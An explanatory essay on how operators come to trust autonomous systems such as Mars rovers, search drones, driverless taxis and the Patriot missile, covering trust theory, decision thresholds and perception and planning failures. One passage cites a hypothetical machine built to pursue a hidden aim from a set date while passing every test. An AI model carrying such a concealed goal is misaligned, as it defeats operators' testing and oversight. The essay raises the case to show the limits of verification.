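# Operators' trust in autonomous systems with limited perception and planning

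## Autonomous systems, their operators and their missions

An autonomous system is a machine that decides how to reach a goal people have given it. Examples include Mars rovers, underwater survey vehicles, driverless taxis and many drones. The operator decides whether to send the machine on a mission, and then supervises it or depends on the result. A mission is a task with a goal, limits on how the machine may reach it, and conditions under which it makes the attempt. Because the operator does not choose the machine's individual actions, sending it out requires trust. Trust here means expecting the machine to help when the outcome is uncertain and failure would cause some loss. The operator needs grounds for that expectation because every such machine sometimes misreads its surroundings or chooses a poor course of action.

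### Automation and autonomy

The definition above follows Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), who wrote *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* for an IEEE working group. They acknowledge that engineers have no universally accepted definition of autonomy. They call a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions in pursuit of goals, with little human intervention, in a complex and unpredictable environment.

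Autonomous systems differ from automated ones in that their environment is unpredictable. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without help and have quite clever software. Leahy and colleagues still count it as automated, because its builders control everything it will meet and can therefore predict everything it will do, including its decisions. A fairly simple machine, on the other hand, can be autonomous if it has to make its own choices in a complex setting. Watson and Scheidt (2005), in *Autonomous Systems*, make nearly the same distinction. They reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that can change their behaviour when something unanticipated happens during operation.

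NASA's Perseverance rover landed in a Martian crater in February 2021, and for more than two years a team on Earth fixed the times of its activities in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). On 5 October 2023 the mission switched to the On Board Planner, software that adjusts the schedule on the spot to current conditions and to how long each activity actually took. The rover's idle time fell significantly. A fixed schedule has to leave slack in case activities run long, and the onboard planner can use that slack when they finish early.

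The rover was already steering itself around rocks before that date, so for a while it combined autonomous driving with an automated timetable. Such mixtures are normal. The US National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) points out that a mission consists of many activities, from launch to recovery, and that designers can give each one a different degree of autonomy. It concludes that no single number can fully express how autonomous a vehicle is. An operator learns more from asking which decisions the machine will make on a particular mission than from such a number.

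### The loop from sensing to action

Autonomous vehicles differ in their hardware, but they all repeat the same cycle of sensing, estimating, planning and acting. The Perseverance rover photographs the terrain as it drives, and its software turns the images into a three-dimensional map of hazards. The rover also needs an estimate of its own position, which its newest software checks against maps made from orbit, according to *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026). Roboticists often treat finding the vehicle's position as a separate task, called localization. Perception in the broad sense covers both tasks, since both use sensor data to estimate the state of the vehicle or its surroundings.

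Planning means using that estimate and a model of what each action does to choose a sequence of actions. The rover's navigation software looks up to 15 m ahead, checks each of the six wheels separately against the height of the ground, and compares routes. It also keeps the rover inside areas that engineers on Earth have marked "keep-in" and outside those marked "keep-out", according to *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the rover and runs it for NASA. The rover then drives to a new position, where its cameras take the next picture.

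The planner works only from the estimate, so even a flawless plan can lead the vehicle into a rock if the map is wrong. The model of actions can also be wrong. Wheels slip or wind pushes an aircraft sideways, and the vehicle ends up somewhere other than planned. The next round of sensing may reveal the difference if perception is good enough to detect it. Most vehicles also carry sensors that monitor the vehicle itself. The National Research Council lists monitoring and diagnosis as a separate function, which detects faults in the vehicle and can prompt a new plan.

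One control loop is seldom enough, because good planning is slow. Watson and Scheidt explain that planning software generally looks for the best plan given all the information it has, and that the time this takes can grow far faster than the size of the problem. This is too slow for steering in response to a sensor, so engineers arrange control in layers that run in parallel. In Watson and Scheidt's example from the sea, the top layer works over hours and plans the route to the point where the vehicle will leave the area. The middle layer works over minutes and carries out the current leg, with only the contingency plans that the system prepared beforehand. The bottom layer works over seconds and reacts to new contacts. The software that keeps a vehicle intact is therefore often different from the software that keeps its mission on course, and either can fail while the other works.

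### Who the operators are and why they delegate

Operators vary widely in how closely they are involved with their machines. Some plan a day's work and wait for the results. Others answer questions at a console or sit behind the wheel as a backup. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no controls but still depends on how the vehicle performs. The National Research Council notes that even with a highly autonomous vehicle, people set the objectives and constraints and often help interpret the sensor data. They hand over the rest for reasons that vary with the setting.

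On Mars the reason is signal delay. The planet is on average 225 million km away, too far for anyone to steer a rover by joystick (JPL, 2026, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*). A signal takes between roughly 4 and 24 minutes one way (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). On 10 December 2025 Perseverance drove 246 m in two and a half hours. At that pace it would travel nearly 80 m during the longest round trip of a signal, about five times as far as its navigation software looks ahead. A driver on Earth would react too late to steer it around rocks. Human planners have instead set waypoints along each route, usually no more than 100 m apart, and left the rover to find its own way between them. For the December drive an AI model chose the waypoints too, so slightly more of the planning passed from people to software.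 Engineers then tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending anything to Mars.

A vehicle under ice has no radio link to its operators. Radio waves die out within a short distance in seawater, and the ice prevents the vehicle from surfacing to raise an antenna or take a satellite fix. Sound travels further but carries little data. Watson and Scheidt write that deep-diving vehicles in general may have to work in unfamiliar areas and cannot always rely on a link to the surface. They compare these vehicles to spacecraft far from Earth, which must also carry a plan, change it when necessary, and respond sensibly to whatever goes wrong.

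An aircraft's operator may be too slow to intervene even when the link to the aircraft is excellent. The National Research Council reproduces a four-level scale of autonomy from a US programme for uncrewed combat aircraft. At the top two levels, the aircraft carries out mission functions by itself when the response time is too short for the operator to intervene. At the third level, the operator can still override or cancel an action within a set time. In the description of the fourth, the operator's only stated role is to receive alerts.

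Driverless taxis rely on autonomy because they far outnumber their operators. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 driverless taxis in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per assistant, although not every car is out at once. Delay matters little, with a median of 150 to 250 milliseconds one way. The assistants answer questions from a car's software rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software may reject their advice. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that the fleet had grown to 4,000 by October 2026 and that Waymo planned to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

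It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the cars depend on this help. US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies in early 2026, and none disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office argued that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. This seems right, because a remote assistant who waits for the car to ask for help will mostly hear about errors the software has noticed, while a backup driver can catch errors it has missed.

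### Specification, verification, validation and testing

Checking whether a machine does its job requires a specification, which is a statement of what the system must and must not do, and under which conditions, that is precise enough to check. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that all techniques for showing a system to be trustworthy need one, whether they use proof, testing or monitoring during use. Writing one is harder than it sounds. For example, the UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. People learn what that means from an instructor and practice, but a program needs something closer to a distance and a speed.

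Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Engineers can sometimes do this by mathematical proof, though for a complex machine they often have to prove things about a simplified model of it. They can also test the system by running it, or a simulation of it, in chosen situations and comparing what happens with what the specification requires. A test gives direct evidence only about the situations it covers. Validation is checking that the specification captures what the system's users need. A system can meet its specification and still not meet those needs if the people who wrote the specification misunderstood the job.

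### The search aircraft

Suppose a walker has not come back from a day in hill country. The coordinator of a rescue team has an uncrewed aircraft that can fly and search without a pilot, and has divided the search area into 100 cells. The aircraft must search every cell, stay at least 30 m above the ground, report any find, and land within 40 minutes. That leaves less than 24 seconds per cell, because the aircraft also needs time to fly out, fly home and take a second look at anything doubtful.

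The coordinator is the operator. The aircraft uses an onboard camera and height sensor to estimate where it is, how the ground rises ahead of it and whether a shape among the rocks is a person. The planner chooses the order in which to search the cells and revises it as the wind changes and the battery drains. Verification would include checking that the aircraft keeps its 30 m over steep ground in every wind the specification covers. Validation would include asking what "search" means. If a cell counted as searched once the aircraft had crossed it, the aircraft could meet the specification without its camera ever viewing the ground.

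Completing this mission and causing no harm are separate outcomes, and all four combinations can occur.

| | Nobody comes to harm | Somebody comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Mission completed** | The aircraft searches every cell, reports the walker's position and lands at minute 38. | The aircraft does all of this, but strikes a member of the rescue team as it lands. |
| **Mission failed** | The aircraft passes over the walker, detects nothing and lands on time. | The aircraft hits a ridge halfway through and falls on another hiker. |

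The walker may die of cold after a failed search. The aircraft did not inflict that harm, so a safety record that counts collisions and injuries from falling aircraft would list no incident. The 30 m rule does not fit neatly into either column. It exists for safety, but an aircraft that clears a ridge by 22 m has broken its specification without hurting anyone.

Safety and success can also conflict. Flying lower gives the camera a better view but leaves the aircraft less room to recover from a gust. Turning back early in a rising wind protects the aircraft but leaves cells unsearched. Crashes are also easier to notice than failed searches. Everyone learns of a crash, but if the aircraft misses a walker, the coordinator's screen looks the same as if the hillside were empty. An operator who has seen a hundred flights without an accident has therefore learned something about the aircraft's safety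 but possibly very little about how well it searches.

The coordinator knows before take-off that the aircraft will fail to recognise some people and will sometimes choose a poor route, and so needs good reason to expect success despite these errors. Leahy and colleagues call this aim "justified confidence", and they say that testing every situation cannot provide it because autonomous systems meet too wide a variety of them. Even operators with a great deal to lose do not wait for a machine without errors. Glare from the Sun spoils the pictures from Perseverance's navigation cameras, so the rover's team parks it by mid-afternoon whenever it is driving toward the Sun. Gough reports that the rover had still covered 45.22 km by October 2026, a record for any world other than Earth, with about 90% of that distance under autonomous navigation. Its operators have had five and a half years with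 one machine in one region of Mars to learn what this error is, when it occurs and how to avoid it. The rescue coordinator may have to decide within minutes whether to rely on the aircraft over a hillside and in a wind where nobody has ever flown it.

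## What it means for an operator to trust a system

The rescue coordinator may launch the search aircraft because they are confident it will find the walker, or because every other team is busy. The launch looks the same either way. Researchers therefore use separate terms for what an operator thinks of a machine, what the operator does with it, how good the machine is, and how well anyone can show this.

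### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and assurance

The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a standard definition, in which trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable, meaning that they could lose something. The agent can be a person or a machine. Under this definition, a spectator at an air show neither trusts nor distrusts the aircraft, because none of the spectator's goals depend on it.

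Reliance is a behaviour, such as when the coordinator launches the aircraft, then crosses off the cells it has searched instead of sending people to check them. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this model, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A coordinator may believe that the aircraft has done well in trials, trust it as a result, and intend to launch it, but have no time to set it up.

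Other researchers place trust at a different point in the chain. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people who work together in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, define it as a state in which people give another party power over some of their goals, believing that they could not have done better alone. A coordinator who rates the aircraft highly, but would search the hillside better on foot, trusts it in Lee and See's sense but not in Razin and Alexander's. Lee and See object to treating trust as an intention or a behaviour because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend and do. This seems a good reason to define trust as an attitude, since otherwise an operator who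 has no choice but to use a machine would count as trusting it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, though not of the machine alone. According to Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
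3. The people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly.

For the search aircraft, the first condition is mostly about completing the mission, the second is mostly about safety, and the third is about the coordinator. For example, the display might turn a cell green once the camera has covered it, even where trees hide the ground. If coordinators regularly take green to mean that nobody is there, the aircraft may be untrustworthy when they use it, even if it flies and detects exactly as designed.

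Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that needs its human driver to take decisive action after hours of boredom. People are so bad at this that the car cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time. Tate also cites early software for spotting cancers in medical images. It helped doctors in controlled experiments, but in clinics it raised costs without improving detection. One explanation is that the doctors in the experiments behaved differently because they knew they were in an experiment.

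Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise it for specified contexts. A system can be trustworthy without being assured. Tate notes that early civil engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

### Where trust, reliance and trustworthiness come apart

| Case | Trust | Reliance | Trustworthiness |
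|---|---|---|---|
| A sound system that nobody uses | Low | None | High, unless the refusal counts against it |
| An unsound system that has been lucky | High | Heavy | Low |
| A system in use only because its operator is overloaded | Low | Heavy | High or low |
| A system that the commander trusts and the operator does not | High in one, low in the other | Depends on who decides | High or low |

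According to Lee and See, some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. Such disuse tends to last because an operator who never runs a controller sees nothing that might change their mind. The strength of this effect depends on the machine. An operator can ignore an aid that marks possible targets on a screen and still notice how often it is right, but can learn about a pump controller only by letting it run the pump.

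*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a way round this. Operators let the software decide what it would do, and check that decision without letting it act. NASA introduced AEGIS, which plans a rover's science observations, in steps like these before letting it carry out the observations itself. Whether a sound but unused system is fully trustworthy depends on how one reads Tate's condition about correct use. The design was at fault if the mill operators refused to use the controllers because they could not understand them. It seems unfair to blame the controllers if the operators believed a false rumour, but Tate's wording does not distinguish between these reasons for refusing.

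The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, illustrates the opposite problem. During the 1991 Gulf War it had several close calls with friendly aircraft. Razin and Alexander report that the Army and its main contractor nevertheless praised the system's success. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. Its operators had time to see that the tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system rather than question it. Tests before the war had included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war. The nine interceptions were evidence that the Patriot could hit missiles, but hardly any evidence that it could distinguish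 them from friendly aircraft.

*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) describes a case in which malevolent programmers build a machine to pursue a hidden aim from a set date. Until then, it behaves perfectly through hundreds of real trials and thousands of simulated ones. The machine was never trustworthy, despite its perfect record.

Hobbs and colleagues report that an operator with a very high workload is likely to rely on an automated aid even without trusting it. Razin and Alexander add that a machine's explanations can increase the workload, since they give the operator more to read. Devitt gives the similar example of people who accept privacy policies they distrust because the app is too useful to give up. A manager who judges a coordinator's trust by how often the coordinator launches the aircraft will therefore overestimate it on the busiest days.

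A commander and an operator can disagree about a system without either having misjudged it. Tate argues that the commander needs assurance, while the operator needs to rely on the system when appropriate, which depends on the interface, training and familiarity as well as on test data. Tate therefore disagrees with Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz, three writers on defence policy who wanted testing to build trust with both by supplying clear data. A good test report may satisfy the commander but make no difference to an operator who has used the system for one afternoon.

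Operators and leaders also have different things to lose. Razin and Alexander note that operators tend to see a machine as expendable because many of them did the same job without it until recently. Leaders feel pressure for a programme to succeed and may put more resources into it after repeated failures. In studies of aerospace automation, Hobbs and colleagues found that trust in the machine grew once operators, engineers and managers understood what the others were accountable for.

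### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier accounts of why one person trusts another and reduced them to three factors. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence in a specific domain. Benevolence is how much the party seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. For example, a junior colleague would be wise not to confess a mistake to a mentor who is skilled and honest but has no particular attachment to them, while a kind mentor who doesn't understand office politics could do real damage.

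The concept of ability applies easily to machines, and a machine's ability, like a person's, is limited to particular domains. An aircraft that is excellent at finding people on open moorland may be poor at finding them in a wood. Lee and See call the corresponding basis of trust in a machine its performance, meaning what it does now and has done before.

Integrity applies only partly to a machine. The search aircraft can keep to its 30 m rule, perhaps more consistently than a tired pilot would. But Mayer and colleagues also judge integrity by whether a party's actions match its words and by its sense of justice, and the aircraft makes no promises and has no sense of justice. Lee and See replace integrity with process, the degree to which the machine's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. The coordinator learns something about process by finding out that the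 software marks a cell as searched only when the camera has had a clear view of the ground.

The aircraft does not want anything, so benevolence does not apply to it. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own but argue that it embodies those of its designers. They replace benevolence with purpose, the degree to which people use the machine as its designers intended. An aircraft built to count sheep on pasture may have a superb camera and still be unsuited to finding an injured person among rocks. Purpose is a much narrower concept than benevolence because it leaves out whether the designers cared about the operator.

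Devitt suggests that integrity, which for her includes motives, honesty and character, may belong to the engineers, designers and companies behind a system. As long as they report honestly to experts such as regulators, the machine itself may not need to convey integrity to its users. All three of Mayer's factors apply to these people and companies, but operators should be most cautious about assuming benevolence. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors in general gain from maximising trust, whether or not that trust is warranted.

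Trust in machines can also develop in a different order from trust between people. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, and benevolence to become more important as the parties get to know each other. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators had read a description of what the automation was for. Their trust was first based on faith in its purpose, and only later on how dependable and predictable it was. This makes sense for a new aircraft, because its operators can read the manual but have not yet seen how it performs.

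### Whether machines can be trusted or only relied on

Philosophers have traditionally said that people trust only conscious agents and merely rely on objects. Devitt illustrates the distinction with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. We rely on a shelf to hold our books, but it is odd to say that we trust it. Unlike a person, who can apologise for failing to do as promised, a shelf has no attitude to what it does. On this view, an operator can rely on the search aircraft but not trust it, because it does not care about the walker or wish to protect its reputation.

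Mayer and colleagues similarly limit trust to a party whom the trusting person perceives to act with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Because the definition depends on what the person perceives, a coordinator who took the aircraft for a willing partner would satisfy it, but the resulting trust would rest on a mistake. Lee and See warn that people are more likely to attribute motives to a machine as it takes on human characteristics such as speech.

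The case for calling it trust rests partly on experiments. In the process control studies that Lee and See review, operators' trust fell after faults and recovered gradually. An equation that tracked these changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could hand a pump over to an automatic controller. The researchers told some of them that the controller was another person. Trust developed similarly in both groups and dropped quickly when performance declined. But trust predicted the decision to delegate more closely when participants knew the controller was a machine. When they believed it was a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared.

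A defender of the traditional view can accept all of this, because the experiments show that people have an attitude much like trust towards machines, but not whether that attitude is fitting. Similarly, people get angry with cars that will not start, but nobody concludes that the car has wronged them.

Devitt questions whether inanimate objects are all alike in this respect. A handler relies on a rescue dog to adapt when it digs through a kind of avalanche it has never encountered. Devitt treats this adaptability as a higher-order form of reliability, which an autonomous system may have to some degree. She leaves open whether the philosophers' requirement of psychological attitudes is misplaced or should influence how engineers design such systems. The dog example weakens the comparison with a shelf, but it isn't decisive because the dog presumably has attitudes towards its handler.

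For an operator, much of this dispute is about what to find out before a launch. We care about people's motives partly because they help us predict what people will do in situations we have not seen. Knowing a machine's process and purpose can help us predict its behavior in the same way, so Lee and See's definition is adequate for deciding whether to delegate. The traditional view seems right that betrayal and blame apply to people, not machines. Devitt's machine with the hidden aim would pass every performance test, and only its builders' honesty could have protected anyone from it.

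### Whether designers can build trust in

Companies and government advisers often say that developers should "build in" trust. Tate thinks this is simply wrong, for reasons that one can set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust in an autonomous system is several things, because regulators, commanders, operators, buyers and the public have different decisions to make and different amounts to lose.
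2. Each group needs its own evidence and arguments, and what persuades one may be irrelevant to another.
3. Trust is a state of the people concerned. It changes with what they see the system do, with familiarity, and with events that have nothing to do with the system.
4. No known design method can produce the right state in all these people in advance. Finding out what each group needs often takes trial and error with the people themselves.
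5. Therefore every important kind of trust requires deliberate action beyond design and testing, and developers cannot build it in as a watchmaker builds in accuracy.

Tate illustrates the second premise with the return of the Boeing 737 Max to American Airlines' fleet. The airline publicised that the first flight carried its president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This information was no use to a regulator, but it might well have reassured passengers.

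Part of the disagreement is about wording. Tate acknowledges that Palmer and Zwillinger's section "Building Trust In" is really about making systems trustworthy. Tate also accepts that designers must deal with the interaction between people and machine from the start, because later changes to training or displays generally cannot repair a bad concept. Design is therefore necessary for appropriate trust, and the dispute is about whether it is sufficient. The fourth premise matters most. It is a claim about the methods available in 2021, so better methods could overturn it.

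Many people who speak of building trust mean doing so through transparency. Tate quotes Konaev, Huang and Chahal, who list transparency, the ability to explain decisions, reliability and good communication as critical to matching trust to a system's merits. Transparency plausibly builds trust by helping operators understand the system. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe two accounts in which trust in automation develops in stages, and both begin with the operator forming an accurate mental model, a picture of the system good enough to predict its behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues consider this understanding as important to trust as the system's performance. They cite work on aircraft automation in which simplifying the algorithms so that users could follow them helped users judge how far to trust the system.

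The best evidence for this side may be how people respond to faults. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large, constant one. They also report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A coordinator who knows that the aircraft misses people in deep shade can send a ground team to the shaded gullies and use the aircraft everywhere else.

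Razin and Alexander call it a myth that more transparency automatically brings more trust. Transparency ought to lower trust in a system that performs poorly. Explanations can also undermine trust in a good system by confusing its operators, and an explanation that oversimplifies how the system reached its decision can push trust too high or too low. Research that Razin and Alexander cite found that users applied a rough rule of thumb about whether to believe the machine, although designers tend to assume that users will examine each explanation critically. The mere appearance of transparency was then enough to raise users' trust.

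These findings leave room for transparency that helps people judge when to rely on a system. Razin and Alexander report strong evidence that people who can predict how a system will change over time have better-judged trust in its capability. Tate values an explanation when it improves people's reliance on a system or their confidence in a specific claim about it. A map of the ground that the aircraft's camera could not see would help the coordinator decide where to send people. A display of which pixels most influenced the detection software might interest an engineer, but it probably would not help the coordinator. Someone has to test such displays with coordinators to find out which ones work, which is close to what Tate meant by saying that developers cannot do it alone in their workshop.

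### How much trust is enough

Suppose that a successful search is worth 1, a failed one costs 9, and leaving the aircraft on the ground is worth 0. A failed search can be worse than none because the coordinator may cross off the right hillside and send everyone elsewhere. If *p* is the chance of success, the average value of flying is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9 = 10*p* − 9.

The average gain per flight is positive only when *p*, the probability of success, is above 0.9. An aircraft that succeeds 95% of the time gains 0.5 per flight on average. One that succeeds 85% of the time loses 0.5, so it should stay on the ground.

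More generally, let success be worth *G*, let failure cost *C*, and let the best alternative be worth *A*. Delegation then pays when

*p* > (*C* + *A*) / (*G* + *C*).

The decision to launch can depend as much on the alternative as on the aircraft. If nobody else can search before morning and waiting is worth −2, the threshold for launching falls from 90% to 70%. If a helicopter crew is standing by and sending it is worth 0.5, the threshold rises to 95%. Launching the same aircraft may therefore be justified one evening and not the next, even if it works equally well on both.

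Devitt makes the same point with degrees of trust between 0 and 1. We might need to trust a brain surgeon to 0.99 but a checkout clerk only to 0.65. If we read these figures as probabilities of success and give not relying on the person a value of 0, the surgeon's threshold implies that failure does 99 times as much harm as success does good, and the clerk's implies a little under twice as much. Devitt also imagines engineers adapting the software of a pepper-picking robot to lift children from a boat. The robot drops one pepper in ten, which is tolerable, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable with children.

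Using a single cost for failure can hide the difference between an unsuccessful mission and a harmful one. The figure of 9 could be the average of 99 harmless failed searches costing 4 each and one fatal crash costing 504. If engineers halved the share of failures that end in a crash, the average cost would fall to 6.5 and the threshold to about 87%. The aircraft would then be worth launching at a lower success rate, even though it was no better at finding people.

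Mayer and colleagues similarly say that people act on their trust when it exceeds the risk they perceive. That risk consists of the possible gains and losses, apart from their view of the other party. In the formula, an operator's trust corresponds to the estimate of *p*, and the other terms describe the situation. Hobbs and colleagues note that two space missions may tolerate different risks of failure. They suggest giving operators several modes with different safety margins, or verifying the system more rigorously for the mission that tolerates less risk.

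The threshold also explains how a commander and an operator can disagree and both be right. Suppose the aircraft succeeds on 95% of flights in light wind and 60% in strong wind, and one flight in ten meets strong wind. Its overall success rate is 91.5%, so a commander who needs 90% can reasonably approve it. The coordinator can just as reasonably refuse to launch it in strong wind. If the coordinator had to fly every time, the average value would be 0.15 per mission. If the coordinator could decline to fly in strong wind, it would be 0.45, provided the coordinator knows how badly wind affects the search and can tell how strong the wind is over the hill.

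## How limited perception and planning make missions fail

Strong wind can make a search fail in at least two ways. It may cause a perception error by shaking the camera so badly that the software misses people it would find on a calm day. It may also expose a planning error if the route is planned for light wind and the battery runs low with a third of the cells unsearched. The coordinator needs to know which is more likely, because people on foot can recheck cells with blurred pictures, but a battery problem calls for a smaller search area before take-off.

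### Errors of perception

Perception can go wrong in five main ways:

| Error | Example from the search aircraft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The software detects nobody in a picture that shows the walker. | The team crosses off the right cell. |
| False alarm | The software reports a person where there is only a shadow. | The aircraft spends battery on a second look. |
| Wrong class | The software detects the walker but labels them a sheep. | The coordinator never hears of the find. |
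| Wrong position | The software recognises the walker but places them 200 m away. | The ground team climbs into the wrong gully. |
| Unfamiliar input | The walker lies under a silver survival blanket, which none of the training pictures included. | Any of the errors above. |

Unfamiliar input is more a cause of the other errors than a separate outcome. It has its own row because nobody can predict which error it will cause, and tests on familiar pictures don't measure how often it will cause one.

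Detection software typically scores each shape and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, because the software reports more shadows as well as more walkers. Suppose that, at a given threshold, the software detects the walker on 90% of passes and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty cells. If the walker is in one of 100 cells, a full search will produce about five false alarms, and only about 15% of all alarms will be real. If each second look takes a minute, the false alarms will use up about five of the aircraft's 40 minutes.

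Misclassifying a real object can have the same effect as a false alarm. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held a driverless vehicle race on mock city streets. Cornell University's car slammed on its brakes 53 times during the six-hour event, according to Campbell (2011), in *Intelligent Autonomy in Robotic Systems*. Eighteen of these stops happened near one concrete barrier that jutted out from its neighbours. The perception software misclassified it as another car, and the planner braked for it. Cornell's car was still one of only six to finish.

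Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, probably crashed because it misjudged its own motion. It calculated its position, speed and tilt by tracking rocks and ridges in pictures from a downward-facing camera, according to NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Engineers had designed this method for flat, pebbly ground, but the 72nd flight, in January 2024, took place over steep and nearly featureless sand ripples. Investigators concluded that the camera had most likely found too little texture to track, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). The helicopter came down with too much sideways speed, and its rotor blades broke. SpaceNews reports that Håvard Grip, the chief pilot for the first half of the mission, thought steep slopes might also have contributed.

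Ingenuity never flew again. Four weeks before its last flight, on its 70th, the helicopter had crossed the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless ground it had ever flown over. The operators knew the conditions had changed, but they had to decide whether a method that had worked so far would work again.

### Errors of planning

Even with perfect perception, a planner can fail because its model of actions is wrong. If the model assumes that the search aircraft covers 12 m of ground per second and a headwind cuts this to 8, a leg planned for four minutes will take six. The model can also be wrong about how people behave. A driving system may measure a pedestrian's position precisely and still wrongly predict that the person will wait at the kerb.

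Planning only a short way ahead causes another error. An aircraft that always flies to the nearest unsearched cell keeps each flight short, but it may leave a few cells scattered around the edges of the area. By the time it returns for them, it may not have enough battery for the long flights between them. A planner with a longer horizon would have sent the aircraft to these cells while it was nearby.

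Looking further ahead takes more computing time. There are more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders in which an aircraft could visit 100 cells, so planners use shortcuts instead of comparing them all. These shortcuts generally find better routes in a minute than in a second. A plan can also arrive too late to be useful. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out this weakness in language models, AI systems that are trained mainly on text but can now also interpret pictures and control robots. The models reason slowly, and the internet connection adds further delay. An aircraft flying at 15 m per second travels 150 m while it waits ten seconds for a command.

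Sometimes no plan can reach the goal. If the wind rises halfway through the search, the aircraft may no longer have enough battery to search every cell and fly home. A planner given only the original goal may continue the search until the aircraft has to land on the hillside. It would be better to search the most likely remaining cells and then turn back. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) treats this choice as a separate function, called goal management. This function selects a set of goals that are compatible in the current situation, and the planner then works out how to achieve them.

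A system also has to recognise when a plan isn't working. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model had to put blocks into a box. The full system succeeded in all four layouts. When the researchers removed the record of its earlier steps, it succeeded in only two. In the others, it picked up the block but kept trying the same unsuccessful placement. Four layouts are too few to give a reliable rate, but a planner with no record of what it has tried is likely to choose the same action when it faces the same picture.

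### When a planner treats an estimate as a fact

Sensor readings are noisy, so perception software can only estimate the state of the world, while a planner must commit to one course of action. Campbell considers this mismatch a critical problem for Cornell's car, in which many simple perception mistakes cascaded into larger failures. He writes that perception research has typically given planners a series of probabilistic snapshots, and that robots have reacted to each one instead of anticipating the next.

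Suppose the search aircraft, which must stay at least 30 m above the ground, estimates its height with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 4 m. A planner that treats the estimate as exact will accept a route with an estimated clearance of 31 m, even though the true clearance will be below 30 m about 40% of the time. To keep the 30 m rule with 99% probability, the planner would need an estimated clearance of just over 39 m, but the extra height would make people harder to see on camera.

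The problem gets worse when the planner chooses between several routes. If ten routes all have a true clearance of exactly 30 m and the errors in their estimates are independent, the highest estimate will be about 36 m on average. A planner that picks the route with the highest estimate is therefore picking the one with the largest overestimate. More thorough planning can make matters worse when the map is poor, because comparing more routes gives the planner more errors to choose from.

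Errors in perception and planning both contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. She was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car running Uber's driving software hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, before she had entered its lane, as Fortune (2019) reports. The software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the label several times. After each change, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

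According to Smart Cities Dive, the software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause needless emergency manoeuvres. Cornell's car had shown that such manoeuvres could be frequent, but the delay made Uber's car slower to respond to a real person. The backup driver had been looking at a phone and reacted too late.

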